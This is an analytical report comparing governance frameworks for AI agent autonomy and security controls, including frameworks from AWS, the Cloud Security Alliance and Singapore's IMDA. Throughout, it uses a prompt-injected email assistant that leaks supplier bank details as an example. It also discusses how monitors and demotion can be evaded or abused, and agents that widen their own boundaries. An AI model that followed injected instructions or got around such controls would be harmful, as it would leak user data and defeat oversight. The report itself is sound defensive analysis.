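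AWS has also begun to offer one of the higher-scope controls to every agent. Its matrix lists authentication of the agent itself only from Scope 3, but in December 2026 AWS previewed a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). The aim is for no agent to have more access than the person it works for. KBY Technologies rightly cautions that an identity helps only if the permissions attached to it are narrow.

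### Progressive autonomy deployment

AWS advises deployers to start at Scope 1 or 2 and move up as their confidence and security capabilities mature, an approach it calls progressive autonomy deployment. In the 2025 matrix, AWS does not say what counts as enough confidence, but its fourth security principle, that agents should earn greater autonomy through evaluation, gives some guidance.

For each proposed action, the deployer records what the agent recommended, what the human decided and what actually happened. If the record shows sustained agreement, the deployer can replace prior approval with review afterwards, and eventually with full autonomy. AWS wants deployers to do this for one type of operation at a time. For example, a company might let the calendar assistant book internal meetings on its own but still require approval for every invitation to an outsider.

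The deployer must also be ready to reduce an agent's autonomy again. AWS recommends software that does this automatically when it detects anomalous behaviour, for instance by requiring approvals again or removing some of the agent's permitted actions. Some limits should stay in place however good the agent's record is, because the possible consequences are unacceptable.

AWS doesn't specify how many decisions or what rate of agreement would justify promoting an agent. Agreement is weak evidence because a reviewer who approves a thousand recommendations without reading them produces the same record as a careful reviewer working with an excellent agent. AWS warns that people who face too many requests start to approve by reflex. Recording what happened after each decision will expose many ordinary mistakes, but if nobody attacked the agent during the trial, the record provides almost no evidence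 of how it would respond to a prompt injection.

### Two quantities on one scale

AWS writes that an agent might combine high agency with low autonomy, or the reverse. But its comparison table gives agency and autonomy the same rating at each scope ("none" at Scope 1, "limited" at Scope 2, "high" at Scope 3 and "full" at Scope 4), so neither combination clearly fits any scope.

An agent might have write access to every production database but need approval for each command. The approvals suggest Scope 2, but the access is much wider than the limited agency AWS gives that scope. If the deployer chooses Scope 2, the agent gets the same list of controls as the calendar assistant, though an attacker who bypassed its approval gate could do far more damage. Another agent might run all day and start its own searches but be unable to change anything. It is too independent for Scope 1, where a human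 starts every task, but has far less than the comprehensive access of Scope 4.

AWS later clarified the boundary between Scopes 2 and 3 in *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, which it wrote for public bodies and regulated organisations. An agent is at Scope 3 or higher if it can take any action that modifies state (stored data or settings) without a human approving that specific action. If a human must approve every such change, the agent is at Scope 2. Two assessors who knew how the agent was configured would usually agree on its scope.

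The rule is this precise because it leaves out agency. A calendar assistant that saves an unsent draft without approval has modified stored data, so it belongs at Scope 3 or above, along with an agent that reconfigures a company's firewalls. The rule doesn't help classify the agent that searches all day, because that agent doesn't modify anything.

AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates technical failures in a customer's cloud systems, is difficult to place in a single scope. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, a support ticket or an alarm can trigger an investigation automatically, and the agent posts its findings back to the ticket. AWS documentation from before August 2026 described tools that could open tickets and support cases but could not change any other resources. The agent resembles Scope 4 because events can start it, and Scope 1 because its investigations are read-only,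 but updating a ticket without approval is enough for Scope 3.

On 25 August 2026, AWS gave the agent the ability to change resources with human approval for each change, as in Scope 2. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes a test of this ability on two simulated failures. In the first, the agent asked for permission to add a missing network route, received it and restored the connection. In the second, the repair needed a new firewall rule, which the agent could not add because that operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions.

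The ready-made permission policy for these changes covers almost everything outside account and identity management, but AWS treats it as an upper limit. After each approval, the agent receives temporary credentials for the approved operation only, and it will not delete resources even if the operator agrees. These are sensible protections for an agent with wide potential access and little freedom to use it, but AWS built them around individual operations, and a security team would not have arrived at them by assigning a single scope to the whole product.

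### Which actions need approval

Scope 2 depends on human approval, and AWS describes the actions that need approval in three different ways. It first requires approval for all "actions of consequence", which it does not define. It then says the agent cannot modify external systems or access sensitive resources without authorisation. In the comparison table, it requires approval for all changes.

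These descriptions lead to different results for the email assistant's search for supplier bank details. A gate on changes would let the search run because it doesn't change anything, but a gate on access to sensitive resources would hold it, so the attacker's instruction would fail one step earlier.

In its security principles, AWS gives examples of high-consequence operations: modifying high-value production data, starting financial transactions and sending sensitive information outside the organisation. A deployer could turn these into a list for ordinary software to enforce, but would still have to decide which data is high-value and which information is sensitive.

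AWS recommends reserving human decisions for operations like these and letting routine, low-risk actions proceed. This is good advice because it gives reviewers fewer requests to read. But under the rule on modifying state, an agent that makes even routine changes without approval is no longer in Scope 2. A company that stops requiring approval for harmless drafts therefore moves its agent to Scope 3 and takes on the extra monitoring listed there, even though its remaining approvals may work better than before.

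### Huang's two-dimensional grid

*Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposes two fixes. Huang co-chairs the AI safety working group of the Cloud Security Alliance, whose own scale has six levels. The first fix is to rename Scope 1 "Read-Only Limited Agency", because an agent that only reads can still choose its sources, combine personal data and reveal confidential information. The new name is more accurate and may stop deployers from assuming that a read-only agent is harmless.

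The second fix splits the scale into two axes, as Singapore's IMDA also does in a diagram. One axis is whether an agent can read, write or do both. The other is its degree of autonomy: a human approves most or all decisions, a human oversees only high-risk operations, or the agent acts alone and people review its actions afterwards. Huang calls this second axis "agency", the word AWS uses for the first. Each axis runs from 1 to 3, and multiplying the two values gives a risk score.

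| Data operations | Low autonomy (1) | Medium autonomy (2) | High autonomy (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write-only (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Read and write (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The grid does have a place for agents that AWS's scale cannot fit, such as highly autonomous read-only ones. Huang's example is a fraud detector that searches millions of transactions a day and flags suspicious ones for people to review. The grid's controls are also far more specific than AWS's. They include a limit of 100,000 queries an hour and an alert when one session touches more than 50,000 customer records, although Huang does not explain how to choose these figures.

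A deployer can also move along the two axes separately. In one suggested path, an agent reaches high autonomy while it has read-only access, then drops back to medium autonomy when it gains write access. This combination of more access and closer supervision would be hard to express on a single scale.

The risk score works less well. The fraud detector scores 3, which calls for enhanced monitoring, while a write-only agent that needs approval for every change scores 2, which calls for standard controls. Yet Huang argues that the fraud detector is inherently less risky because it cannot write. A security team would have to choose between the score and Huang's argument. Multiplying the axes also assumes that their steps are comparable, and Huang offers no evidence for that.

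Splitting the scale leaves other problems unsolved. Permission scope distinguishes only between reading and writing, so an agent that reads one calendar gets the same value as one that reads every customer's records. The score also omits reversibility, so an agent that adds a calendar entry and one that erases a backup can both count as write-only. Medium autonomy depends on which operations are high-risk, but Huang defines these no more precisely than AWS defines actions of consequence. The grid solves the problem of placement, but choosing an agent's controls still requires judgement about what the agent can reach and damage.

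### Boundaries that adjust themselves

At Scope 4, AWS lists "self-adjusting boundaries" and "autonomous limit adaptation" as controls. It also says agents at this scope can recursively improve themselves and expand their own capabilities, while telling deployers to prevent unauthorised expansion. These entries are hard to interpret, because a limit that an agent can widen gives little protection once an attacker has influenced the agent.

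In its third security principle, by contrast, AWS asks for deterministic controls outside the agent, meaning software that applies fully specified rules and that the model cannot override. AWS calls the result a security box, and every interaction between the agent and the outside world must pass through it. AWS reasons that a model open to prompt injection cannot reliably enforce its own limits.

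Other organisations agree. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 replies to NIST's request. Several, including those from Perplexity and CrowdStrike, call for at least one deterministic layer outside the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that security specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, recommend that software deny every tool call unless a policy allows it.

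AWS's two positions are compatible if people set a fixed outer limit on the agent and software adjusts an inner one according to fixed rules. The inner limit might tighten when the agent behaves strangely and relax later, but it could never pass the outer one. The AWS summary page *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* supports this reading, because it adds that Scope 4 agents should never operate outside their designed purpose. However, a designed purpose is not yet an enforceable rule, and AWS lists no fixed outer limit among the perimeters for Scope 4.

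Greenlight, a newer AWS service, shows how boundaries can change without the agent changing them. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that AWS released Greenlight in preview on 1 December 2026 and that it uses mathematical logic to prove that agents will stay within set rules. A team writes rules in ordinary language, and Greenlight turns them into deterministic ones. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that it also looks for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of access that could allow an unintended action.

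CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) explains that Greenlight's rules are kept where the agent can't see or change them, and that they can depend on what has already happened in a task. A company could use such a rule to stop the email assistant from writing to outside addresses once it has opened a message containing bank details. The rule would block the injected email even if no person had to approve it. When Greenlight encounters a new situation, it proposes better rules for people to approve. AWS intends Greenlight for agents that run with few interruptions, but its 2025 matrix lists human approval of changed constraints as a Scope 2 control.

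The proof covers only what the rules and tools represent correctly. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, gives the example of an identity check that wrongly returns "verified", which the proof does not cover. He adds that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent without showing that it is the right one.

AWS expects that specialised AI agents, because they can consider more context, might eventually replace some of the deterministic limits on other agents. If these specialised agents rely on language models, they would share the weakness that led AWS to put its controls outside the model. AWS says that only experience and evaluation could justify the change, and it expects some deterministic boundaries to remain for the foreseeable future.

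## The Cloud Security Alliance's six autonomy levels

Reavis proposed the scale in January 2026 as "an invitation to a conversation rather than a finished proposal". Its levels differ mainly in what a human approves: each action, a whole plan, a set of boundaries, or nothing in advance. Like AWS, Reavis puts agents that can improve themselves at the top, but advises companies not to deploy them, whereas AWS lists controls for them.

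| Level | What the agent may do | Mechanism it needs | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Inform and recommend, while humans act | Checks on output quality and information leaks | Not specified |
| 1, assisted | Act once a human approves the action | Approval gate | Business owner |
| 2, supervised | Carry out a plan or batch that a human approved | Limits that keep it within the plan; progress monitoring; pause, cancel and rollback | Manager and security team |
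| 3, conditional | Decide and act within boundaries | Machine-readable boundaries; software that enforces them; escalation to a human; logs | Formal review board |
| 4, high | Act across a broad scope without approvals | Continuous monitoring; anomaly detection; kill switch; logs | Executives, who document that they accept the risk |
| 5, full | Set its own goals and possibly change its own behaviour | No adequate mechanism exists yet | Not for enterprise deployment |

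### From approving actions to watching for anomalies

At Level 1, the email assistant shows the employee every message before sending it. At Level 2, the employee might approve a plan to answer the morning's routine mail, and the assistant would then carry out the plan without asking again. If the employee approves the plan before the assistant opens the messages, the assistant reads the attacker's instruction after the only human check.

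The protection at Level 2 therefore depends on how specific the plan is. If the plan names the twelve people who will get a reply, software can block a message to anyone else. It can't block much if the plan is only to "deal with the routine mail". Even with the specific plan, an attacker who is one of the twelve could ask for the reply to include the bank details.

At Level 3, people set standing boundaries. Reavis gives examples based on the type of action (the agent may modify configuration files but not delete them), the system (development but not production) and the value (expenses up to $1,000). Software checks each proposed action against the boundaries, then permits it, blocks and logs it, or sends it to a human. The deployer also needs a limit on the total, because a hijacked agent could approve fifty claims of $900 without reaching the $1,000 limit on a single action.

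Reavis considers a Level 3 agent quite safe if its boundaries are narrow and software enforces them. Such an agent could well be safer than a Level 2 agent with a vague plan.

At Level 4, people watch for anomalies and intervene when something looks wrong, but they no longer approve actions or define narrow boundaries. Reavis suggests this level for routine work, such as adjusting cloud capacity, at a scale where approvals are impractical. Most of the required controls detect problems or limit further damage. A kill switch, for example, can stop the assistant from sending more emails but can't recall those already sent.

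Reavis thinks Level 5 is unfit for enterprise use because the control mechanisms it would need don't exist, and he advises organisations to treat it as a research question. It is probably hard to control because the controls at lower levels compare the agent's behaviour with something people set in advance, such as an approved plan, a boundary or a description of normal behaviour. If an agent can choose new goals and change how it behaves, monitoring software has no stable standard for what counts as an anomaly.

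### Authorisation and review

Under Reavis's proposal, a team that wants more autonomy for its agent must convince more senior people. Reviews also become more frequent, from perhaps once a year at Level 1 to once a week at Level 4. The weekly review checks that the monitoring works, that nobody has missed an anomaly and that the executives' acceptance of the risk still makes sense. Reavis doesn't suggest intervals for Levels 2 and 3.

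These requirements are easy to check, but basing them on autonomy alone can subject low-risk agents to more scrutiny than high-risk ones. A Level 4 agent that summarises public news would need an executive's signature and weekly reviews. An agent that prepares multimillion-dollar payments for approval would be at Level 1 and need only a business owner's consent and an annual review.

To address this, Reavis proposes a second table that combines autonomy with capability. For payments, an organisation might require approval of each transaction at Level 1, limit batches at Level 2, and limit amounts and vendors at Level 3. Agents that run code might need a sandbox at every level. Reavis also asks whether any agent should have Level 4 autonomy over money, physical systems or irreversible operations, but leaves the answer to each organisation.

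### The Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment

The Alliance already had a way to combine autonomy with other factors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies four scores:

Risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

| Factor | Low (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System criticality | Nonessential analysis or convenience | Affects customers, productivity or routine controls, but has workable fallbacks | Revenue, safety, security or legal duties depend on it |
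| Autonomy | Recommends, but cannot make changes | Takes bounded actions under approvals, rate limits or policies | Chains tools, launches jobs or other agents, or adapts across sessions |
| Access permissions | Narrow, read-only access to nonsensitive data | Targeted changes, or access to sensitive data within strong separation | Can change production systems or policies, or impersonate users |
| Impact radius | Isolation, rate limits and easy rollback contain any single failure | Not described | Harm can spread widely and rollback is difficult |

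The white paper mentions a five-point scale, but its scoring table runs only from 1 to 3, so totals range from 1 to 81.

Suppose a news agent runs all night without supervision. It searches public trade news, launches other agents to read the articles and leaves a summary for the marketing team. It has no access to company data, and nothing important depends on it. It scores 3 for autonomy but 1 for each of the other three factors, so its total is low despite its high autonomy (1 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3).

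The white paper's high-risk example is an agent that can change access rules in production systems. Its scores are 3 for criticality, 2 for autonomy, 3 for permission and 3 for impact, which multiply to 54. The white paper gives the total as 48, as does the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), but no four scores from 1 to 3 can produce that number. If the company limited this agent to recommending changes but left its access in place, its autonomy score would fall to 1 and its total to 27, still nine times the news agent's.

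Multiplying the scores sensibly makes extra autonomy count for more when an agent can do more damage. Raising autonomy from 2 to 3 adds one point to the news agent's total but 27 points to the total of the agent that changes access rules. By contrast, the method of Liu and colleagues would put both agents in the top tier at autonomy 3, because a 3 on any dimension is enough.

The exact totals are less reliable. As with Huang's grid, nobody has shown that a score of 3 represents three times the risk of a 1. The factors also overlap. The Cloud Security Alliance defines impact as the worst plausible harm given the autonomy and permissions the organisation has granted, so autonomy and permissions can each count twice. Its autonomy score also falls if an agent has narrow tool permissions or if people can roll back its actions, although these concern permission scope and reversibility rather than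 autonomy.

The scoring can also become circular. An approval gate lowers an agent's autonomy score, which may put the agent in a lower tier that requires fewer controls. If a company then removed the gate because the lower tier didn't require it, the lower score would no longer apply. The Alliance partly guards against this by asking organisations to rescore systems after material changes and to demand evidence that the controls are in use.

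### Choosing from the AI Controls Matrix

The assessment sorts systems into low-, medium- and high-risk tiers, which determine how much of the AI Controls Matrix applies. The matrix is the Alliance's catalogue of safeguards for AI systems. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with assessment and audit materials, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

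Low-risk systems need basic controls such as a governance policy, data protection and limits on who can use or modify the system. Medium-risk systems add measures such as testing against adversarial inputs, fuller logging and plans for AI incidents. High-risk systems need all relevant controls, including independent audits at least once a year, fixed limits on actions and a kill switch.

A system's risk tier is a better guide to how many controls it needs than to which ones. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a hypothetical company that applies 150 controls to a medium-risk system and every available control to a high-risk one. It doesn't list the 150, so two companies could agree on a system's tier and still choose different controls. The Alliance does ask companies to record why they left out any control for a medium- or high-risk system, so an auditor can at least examine their reasons.

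It also isn't always clear which tier an agent belongs in, because the white paper describes the tiers by the harm a failure could cause and doesn't link them to ranges of scores. On one plausible scoring, the email assistant with an approval gate gets 1 for criticality and 2 for each of the other factors, for a score of 8. Removing the gate raises autonomy to 3 and the score to 12, but the formula doesn't determine whether the assistant now needs more controls.

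One of the white paper's examples is a tightly sandboxed agent that sorts an inbox and drafts replies. The Alliance considers it low-risk because the user would probably notice a bad draft. That reasoning no longer holds once the agent can send mail unsupervised.

Reavis hopes that the six levels could make the autonomy score more consistent, but doesn't convert levels into scores. Going by the definitions, Level 0 would score 1, Levels 1 to 3 would mostly score 2, and Levels 4 and 5 would score 3. Approving every email and approving a whole morning's plan would then count the same in the total. The two methods can also conflict. As a Level 4 system, the news agent would need executive authorisation, but its total of 3 suggests that it is low-risk, and the Alliance says organisations may approve low-risk systems quickly.

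### The Alliance's move towards four levels

A second version of Reavis's levels appeared in March 2026, after a review of ten incidents. It is labeled as unofficial AI-assisted research, so it is not an adopted standard.

The Alliance has since given more support to a different scale. Five days after Reavis's proposal, it published *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), which has four levels named after jobs. An Intern only reads and reports, a Junior acts after a human approves each action, a Senior acts within set limits and tells people afterwards, and a Principal runs autonomously within an approved domain. The framework's developer, Josh Woodruff, has agreed to transfer its stewardship to the CSAI Foundation, a nonprofit that the Alliance launched. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* lists the framework as one of two flagship specifications.

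In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance released *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) for open peer review. The paper builds the four levels, rather than the six, into the Alliance's wider plan for governing agents. It is still a draft, but it is a firmer step than Reavis's invitation.

The Agentic Trust Framework is also more specific than Reavis about how an agent moves up. The agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior. Each promotion also depends on performance, security checks, business value, the incident record and formal sign-off. A Junior needs accuracy above 95% to become a Senior, and a Senior needs more than 99% to become a Principal.

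But elsewhere the framework applies the 95% requirement to the share of recommendations that people accept, a measure with the same weakness as AWS's record of agreement. The framework relies on this measure in its one case study, in which a healthcare IT team approved more than 95% of an agent's recommendations without changes.

More seriously, the framework requires penetration testing for promotion to Senior but doesn't require adversarial testing until promotion to Principal. A Senior agent already acts without prior approval, so the email assistant could start sending mail on its own before anyone had to test it with hostile messages. A deployer would do better to run that test before removing the approval requirement.

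### How many levels, and how many per agent

Reavis asks whether three levels (human-controlled, bounded autonomy and broad autonomy) would be enough. A reasonable test is whether merging two levels would hide a difference in the controls they need. Approving each action and approving a plan should stay separate, because an injected instruction can arrive after someone has approved the plan. The Agentic Trust Framework has no obvious place for plan approval. A coding agent that makes dozens of changes under one approved plan has more freedom than the framework's Junior level allows, but lacks the Senior level's standing permission to act. Removing Level 5 wouldn't affect any deployment that Reavis recommends.

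Reavis also asks whether one agent can hold several levels without making the scheme unwieldy. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) offers a practical answer for agents that security teams use. The team grants authority for one kind of action at a time and keeps a table with one row per workflow. Each row records the autonomy level, the person responsible for it and the date the grant expires.

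AWS also recommends granting autonomy for one type of operation at a time. The expiry date adds a safeguard because someone has to decide again whether the agent should keep its autonomy.

Rating workflows separately can miss dangerous combinations. Searching the mailbox without approval and sending routine replies each look harmless in their own rows, but together they are enough to steal the bank details. Someone therefore has to review the rows as a set, including any access the workflows share.

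### Verifying a claimed level

Reavis leaves open what evidence would prove that an agent operates at its claimed level. Because most of the levels depend on a specific mechanism, an auditor could test that mechanism directly:

- At Level 1, the auditor could match every action in the log to an earlier approval, then try to run an action without one.
- At Level 2, the auditor could compare the agent's actions with the approved plan and attempt one outside it.
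- At Level 3, the auditor could submit an expense of $1,001 and check that it reaches a human.
- At Level 4, the auditor could stage an anomaly, see whether anyone notices and time the kill switch. *The Agentic Trust Framework* requires a manual kill switch to work in under a second.

The auditor would also need to check whether the agent can get around the mechanism. If the agent holds a password that works directly on the mail server, even a perfect approval log proves very little. The log itself must be hard to alter, which is one reason to give a lower autonomy score in the risk assessment.

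These tests are more direct than Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation because they do not depend on how good the agent is at its work. But they verify only that the controls operate, not that the Level 1 approver reads the requests or that the Level 3 boundaries are in the right place.

### Lowering the level automatically

Reavis suggests that an agent might normally run at Level 3 but drop to Level 1 when software detects an anomaly, during a security incident, or in an unusually sensitive context. The Agentic Trust Framework similarly demotes a Principal automatically after any significant incident.

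AWS describes a working design on its Architecture Blog that gives each agent a trust score and looks up its current tier on every call. The system demotes an agent immediately if its safety score falls below the tier's minimum or if it detects a prompt injection. To enter a tier, an agent needs a score five points above the minimum. If the minimum were 70, an agent that fell to 69 would have to reach 75 before moving back up, so small changes in its score would not keep switching it between tiers.

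This protects the email assistant only if it acts before an email is sent. AWS checks each tool call before it runs, partly by searching for known injection phrases, because a later evaluation cannot undo damage. If the attacker's hidden text contains one of those phrases, the system can block the call and demote the agent. But the attacker can also ask for the supplier's bank details in an ordinary sentence, which might not match any known phrase. If a later evaluation detects the theft, demoting the agent prevents another email, but the bank details have already been sent.

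Automatic lowering is therefore more useful against harm that builds up over many actions. If an agent starts corrupting thousands of records, dropping it to Level 1 after the first fifty could prevent most of the damage. For a single irreversible action, the deployer needs a control that works beforehand, whatever the agent's current level.

Lowering the level can also cause problems. An attacker could send messages full of known injection phrases just to force the assistant back to Level 1, leaving the employee with hundreds of approval requests and more tempted to approve them without reading. A demotion overnight may stop the work altogether if nobody is awake to approve it. Demotion is especially awkward for agents that defend networks, which Reavis gives as an example of Level 4, because dropping to Level 1 during a security incident slows them down when the organisation most needs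 speed. A deployer could instead keep a few reversible defensive actions automatic, such as isolating a laptop, and require approval for the rest.

Restoring a demoted agent's autonomy level needs more care than lowering it, because a good score after the demotion may mean only that the attacker has stopped. Any malicious instructions saved in the agent's memory would still be there. The Agentic Trust Framework requires people to find the root cause of past incidents and verify the fix before promoting an agent to Senior or Principal. Deployers could apply the same rule before restoring a demoted agent.

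## How Singapore weighs autonomy, reversibility and access

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the country's framework for agents in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to her ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it offers guidance to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework has no scale of autonomy levels. It describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from the user-role levels, but attaches no controls to them. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that it also does not sort systems into risk classes as the EU's AI Act does.

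The deployer weighs a list of factors, chooses limits and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The government may ask for more in future. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reports that the current guidelines cover agents while the government reviews its safeguards. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) links that review to the growing autonomy of AI systems.

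### Likelihood and impact

IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. Autonomy counts towards likelihood, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable. The scope and reversibility of the agent's actions and its access to sensitive data count towards impact.

| Factor | Affects | Example of lower risk | Example of higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Uses its own judgement at every step |
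| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working through a sequence | Several agents deciding things together |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | In-house agent | Vendor's agent with limited transparency |
| Access to external systems | Both | Internal or sandboxed tools | The web or other companies' services |
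| Domain and use | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Only reads, with a few tools | Writes, or can operate any program on a computer |
| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation |

External access can let attackers in and data out. An attacker could reach the email assistant through incoming messages, and data could leave through its send tool. IMDA recommends finding such routes with taint tracing, in which the deployer maps how untrusted data can move through the system.

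The autonomy factor covers only whether the agent follows a procedure or makes its own plan, whereas IMDA's definition of autonomy also includes human involvement. An assessor who applied the factor literally would rate the email assistant the same with and without its approval gate. Most assessors would probably count the gate anyway, based on the definition rather than the list of factors.

The list also has no scores or weights, so two assessors could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether to deploy the agent. IMDA leaves that decision to the organisation.

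### When reversibility matters more than autonomy

An example with illustrative numbers shows how likelihood and impact combine. A company's agent makes 1,000 supplier payments a month. It sends one of them to the wrong account if it follows a fixed procedure, and four if it uses its own judgement. When payments are instant, each mistake costs $5,000. If the bank holds payments for a day, a clerk can cancel a wrong one at a cost of $50 in staff time.

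The expected monthly loss is the number of wrong payments multiplied by the cost of each:

| | Fixed procedure (1 mistake) | Own judgement (4 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Payments held for a day | $50 | $200 |
| Instant payments | $5,000 | $20,000 |

More autonomy multiplies the loss by 4, while instant payment multiplies it by 100, so the company would lose 25 times as much with the tightly controlled agent on instant payments as with the freer agent on held payments. A security team that looked only at autonomy would put its strongest controls on the freer agent, even though that agent would lose less.

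The result depends on how much it costs to undo a mistake. If each cancellation cost $2,500, holding payments would only halve the loss, while the fixed procedure would still cut it to a quarter.

It also depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. If the clerk catches a share *d* of the wrong payments within the day, the average cost of a mistake is 50*d* + 5,000(1 − *d*). At *d* = 0.9 the average is $545, so the hold still helps far more than the procedure. If *d* is below about 0.76, the average is above $1,250 and the procedure helps more.

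Averages like these are a better guide to accidents than to attacks, because someone who had hijacked the agent would choose a large payment and might send it just before a holiday, when no clerk is checking.

### From risk factors to controls

IMDA recommends kinds of limits that correspond to the factors, rather than a fixed list of controls for each level of risk. The deployer limits access by applying least privilege. For instance, a coding assistant that already has current software documentation may not need a general web search. The deployer limits autonomy by writing a standard operating procedure for the agent to follow, and limits damage by running risky tasks such as code execution in a sandbox and preparing a way to take the agent offline.

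IMDA recommends approval gates for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, making payments or sending communications. It also suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and for actions that exceed limits set by users. If the approver is unreachable, or no policy covers a new kind of action, the system should refuse by default.

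Read strictly, this would require approval for every outgoing email and bring back the workload that led the email assistant's deployer to remove that requirement. A deployer could require approval only for messages to unfamiliar addresses, which would fit the category of unusual behaviour, but would then be allowing some irreversible actions without approval.

IMDA, like AWS, prefers to enforce all these limits with deterministic controls rather than prompts. For example, if an agent must follow a sequence of steps, developers should build the sequence into the workflow.

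A trial by Google and three Singapore government agencies supports this advice. They tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the agents sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses on instructions from a malicious source. A list of permitted sites would stop this however the model handled the instructions. When filling in applications for social assistance, the agent also often included unnecessary personal details, sometimes because it treated everything it had received as required. Fixed rules cannot easily define which details are relevant. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards can work better for risks like this, and advises deployers to add monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

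Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, sets a deterministic limit on its payroll agent's transfers, which are irreversible. Before each month's run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and bank details stay inside the hardware, so an injected instruction cannot extract them from the agent. The maximum would not stop the agent from overpaying one employee and underpaying another, as long as the total stayed below it.

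Stronger limits can also justify fewer approvals. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents to its own staff first, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It later let users run them in sandboxes, where the agents could carry out some commands without constantly asking for approval.

Deployers can test whether limits like these hold. Knovel, an AI consultancy, logged in to a property company's internal agent with restricted accounts and asked indirect questions about data those accounts should not reach, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. It then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA released a starter kit for such testing on 14 October 2026. The kit checks which tools and information an agent used, whether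 it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

IMDA also lists a change in autonomy as a material change that may need a full governance review. A deployer who followed this advice would reassess the email assistant before removing its gate.

### Dayos and its three tiers of tickets

Dayos, which sells software that automates office work, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Beforehand, it scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a human could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the tickets into three tiers.

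| Tier | Share of tickets | Severity and reversibility | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Act once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Accounting code updates, failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
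| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

Dayos rates types of task rather than the whole agent, which avoids the wide ranges that arise when one product gets a single level. Each tier also determines how much autonomy the agent has, which links assessment to control much more directly than the general framework does.

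However, the tiers combine severity and reversibility, so they have no obvious place for a severe mistake that is easy to undo or a minor one that is permanent. The tier descriptions also omit the third question, about human review. If people cannot realistically review an action, it is unclear whether the company should automate it because a gate is impractical or prohibit it because nobody can supervise it.

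### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

Dayos puts access requests in Tier 1, its fully reversible tier, and permission changes in Tier 3, its highest. But granting an access request often means changing a permission. The same request for the salary folder could seem to belong in Tier 1 if worded as "please give me access" and in Tier 3 if worded as "please change my permissions".

Dayos may be drawing a sensible distinction between an access request, for access that an employee's role already allows, and a permission change, which alters what the role allows. If so, the agent needs a rule that compares the request with the role, because an attacker can choose the wording of the ticket.

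The larger difficulty is treating a grant of access as reversible. Suppose an agent grants a contractor's request for access to the salary folder. At Dayos, a reviewer checks a sample of Tier 1 actions every two weeks. If the reviewer finds this one ten days later, revoking the access takes seconds and restores the permissions exactly. But the contractor may have read or copied the salaries by then, and revoking access does not undo that.

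Password resets have the same problem. If an impostor requested the reset, a second reset locks the impostor out but does not recover the messages they read. The confirmation step in Tier 1 does not prevent this, because the person who requests the action also confirms it.

Restoring a setting, file or record can undo an action, but undoing its consequences also means reversing whatever people and software did because of it, which may be expensive or impossible. IMDA partly recognises this. It warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale, and describes how a false inventory figure can cause later steps to order too much stock. The company would still have the excess stock after correcting the figure.

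But IMDA's reversibility factor covers only changes to data and systems, so it doesn't apply to reading. An assessor who used the full list would still catch the salary folder under access to sensitive data. Dayos's shorter list has no separate question about data, so the assessor would have to remember to consider the data's sensitivity when judging severity.

A better test of reversibility is what could happen before the action is reversed. That depends on how quickly somebody would notice a mistake and what others could do before then. Access to an empty project folder therefore belongs in Tier 1 and access to salary records belongs in a higher tier, regardless of the ticket's label.

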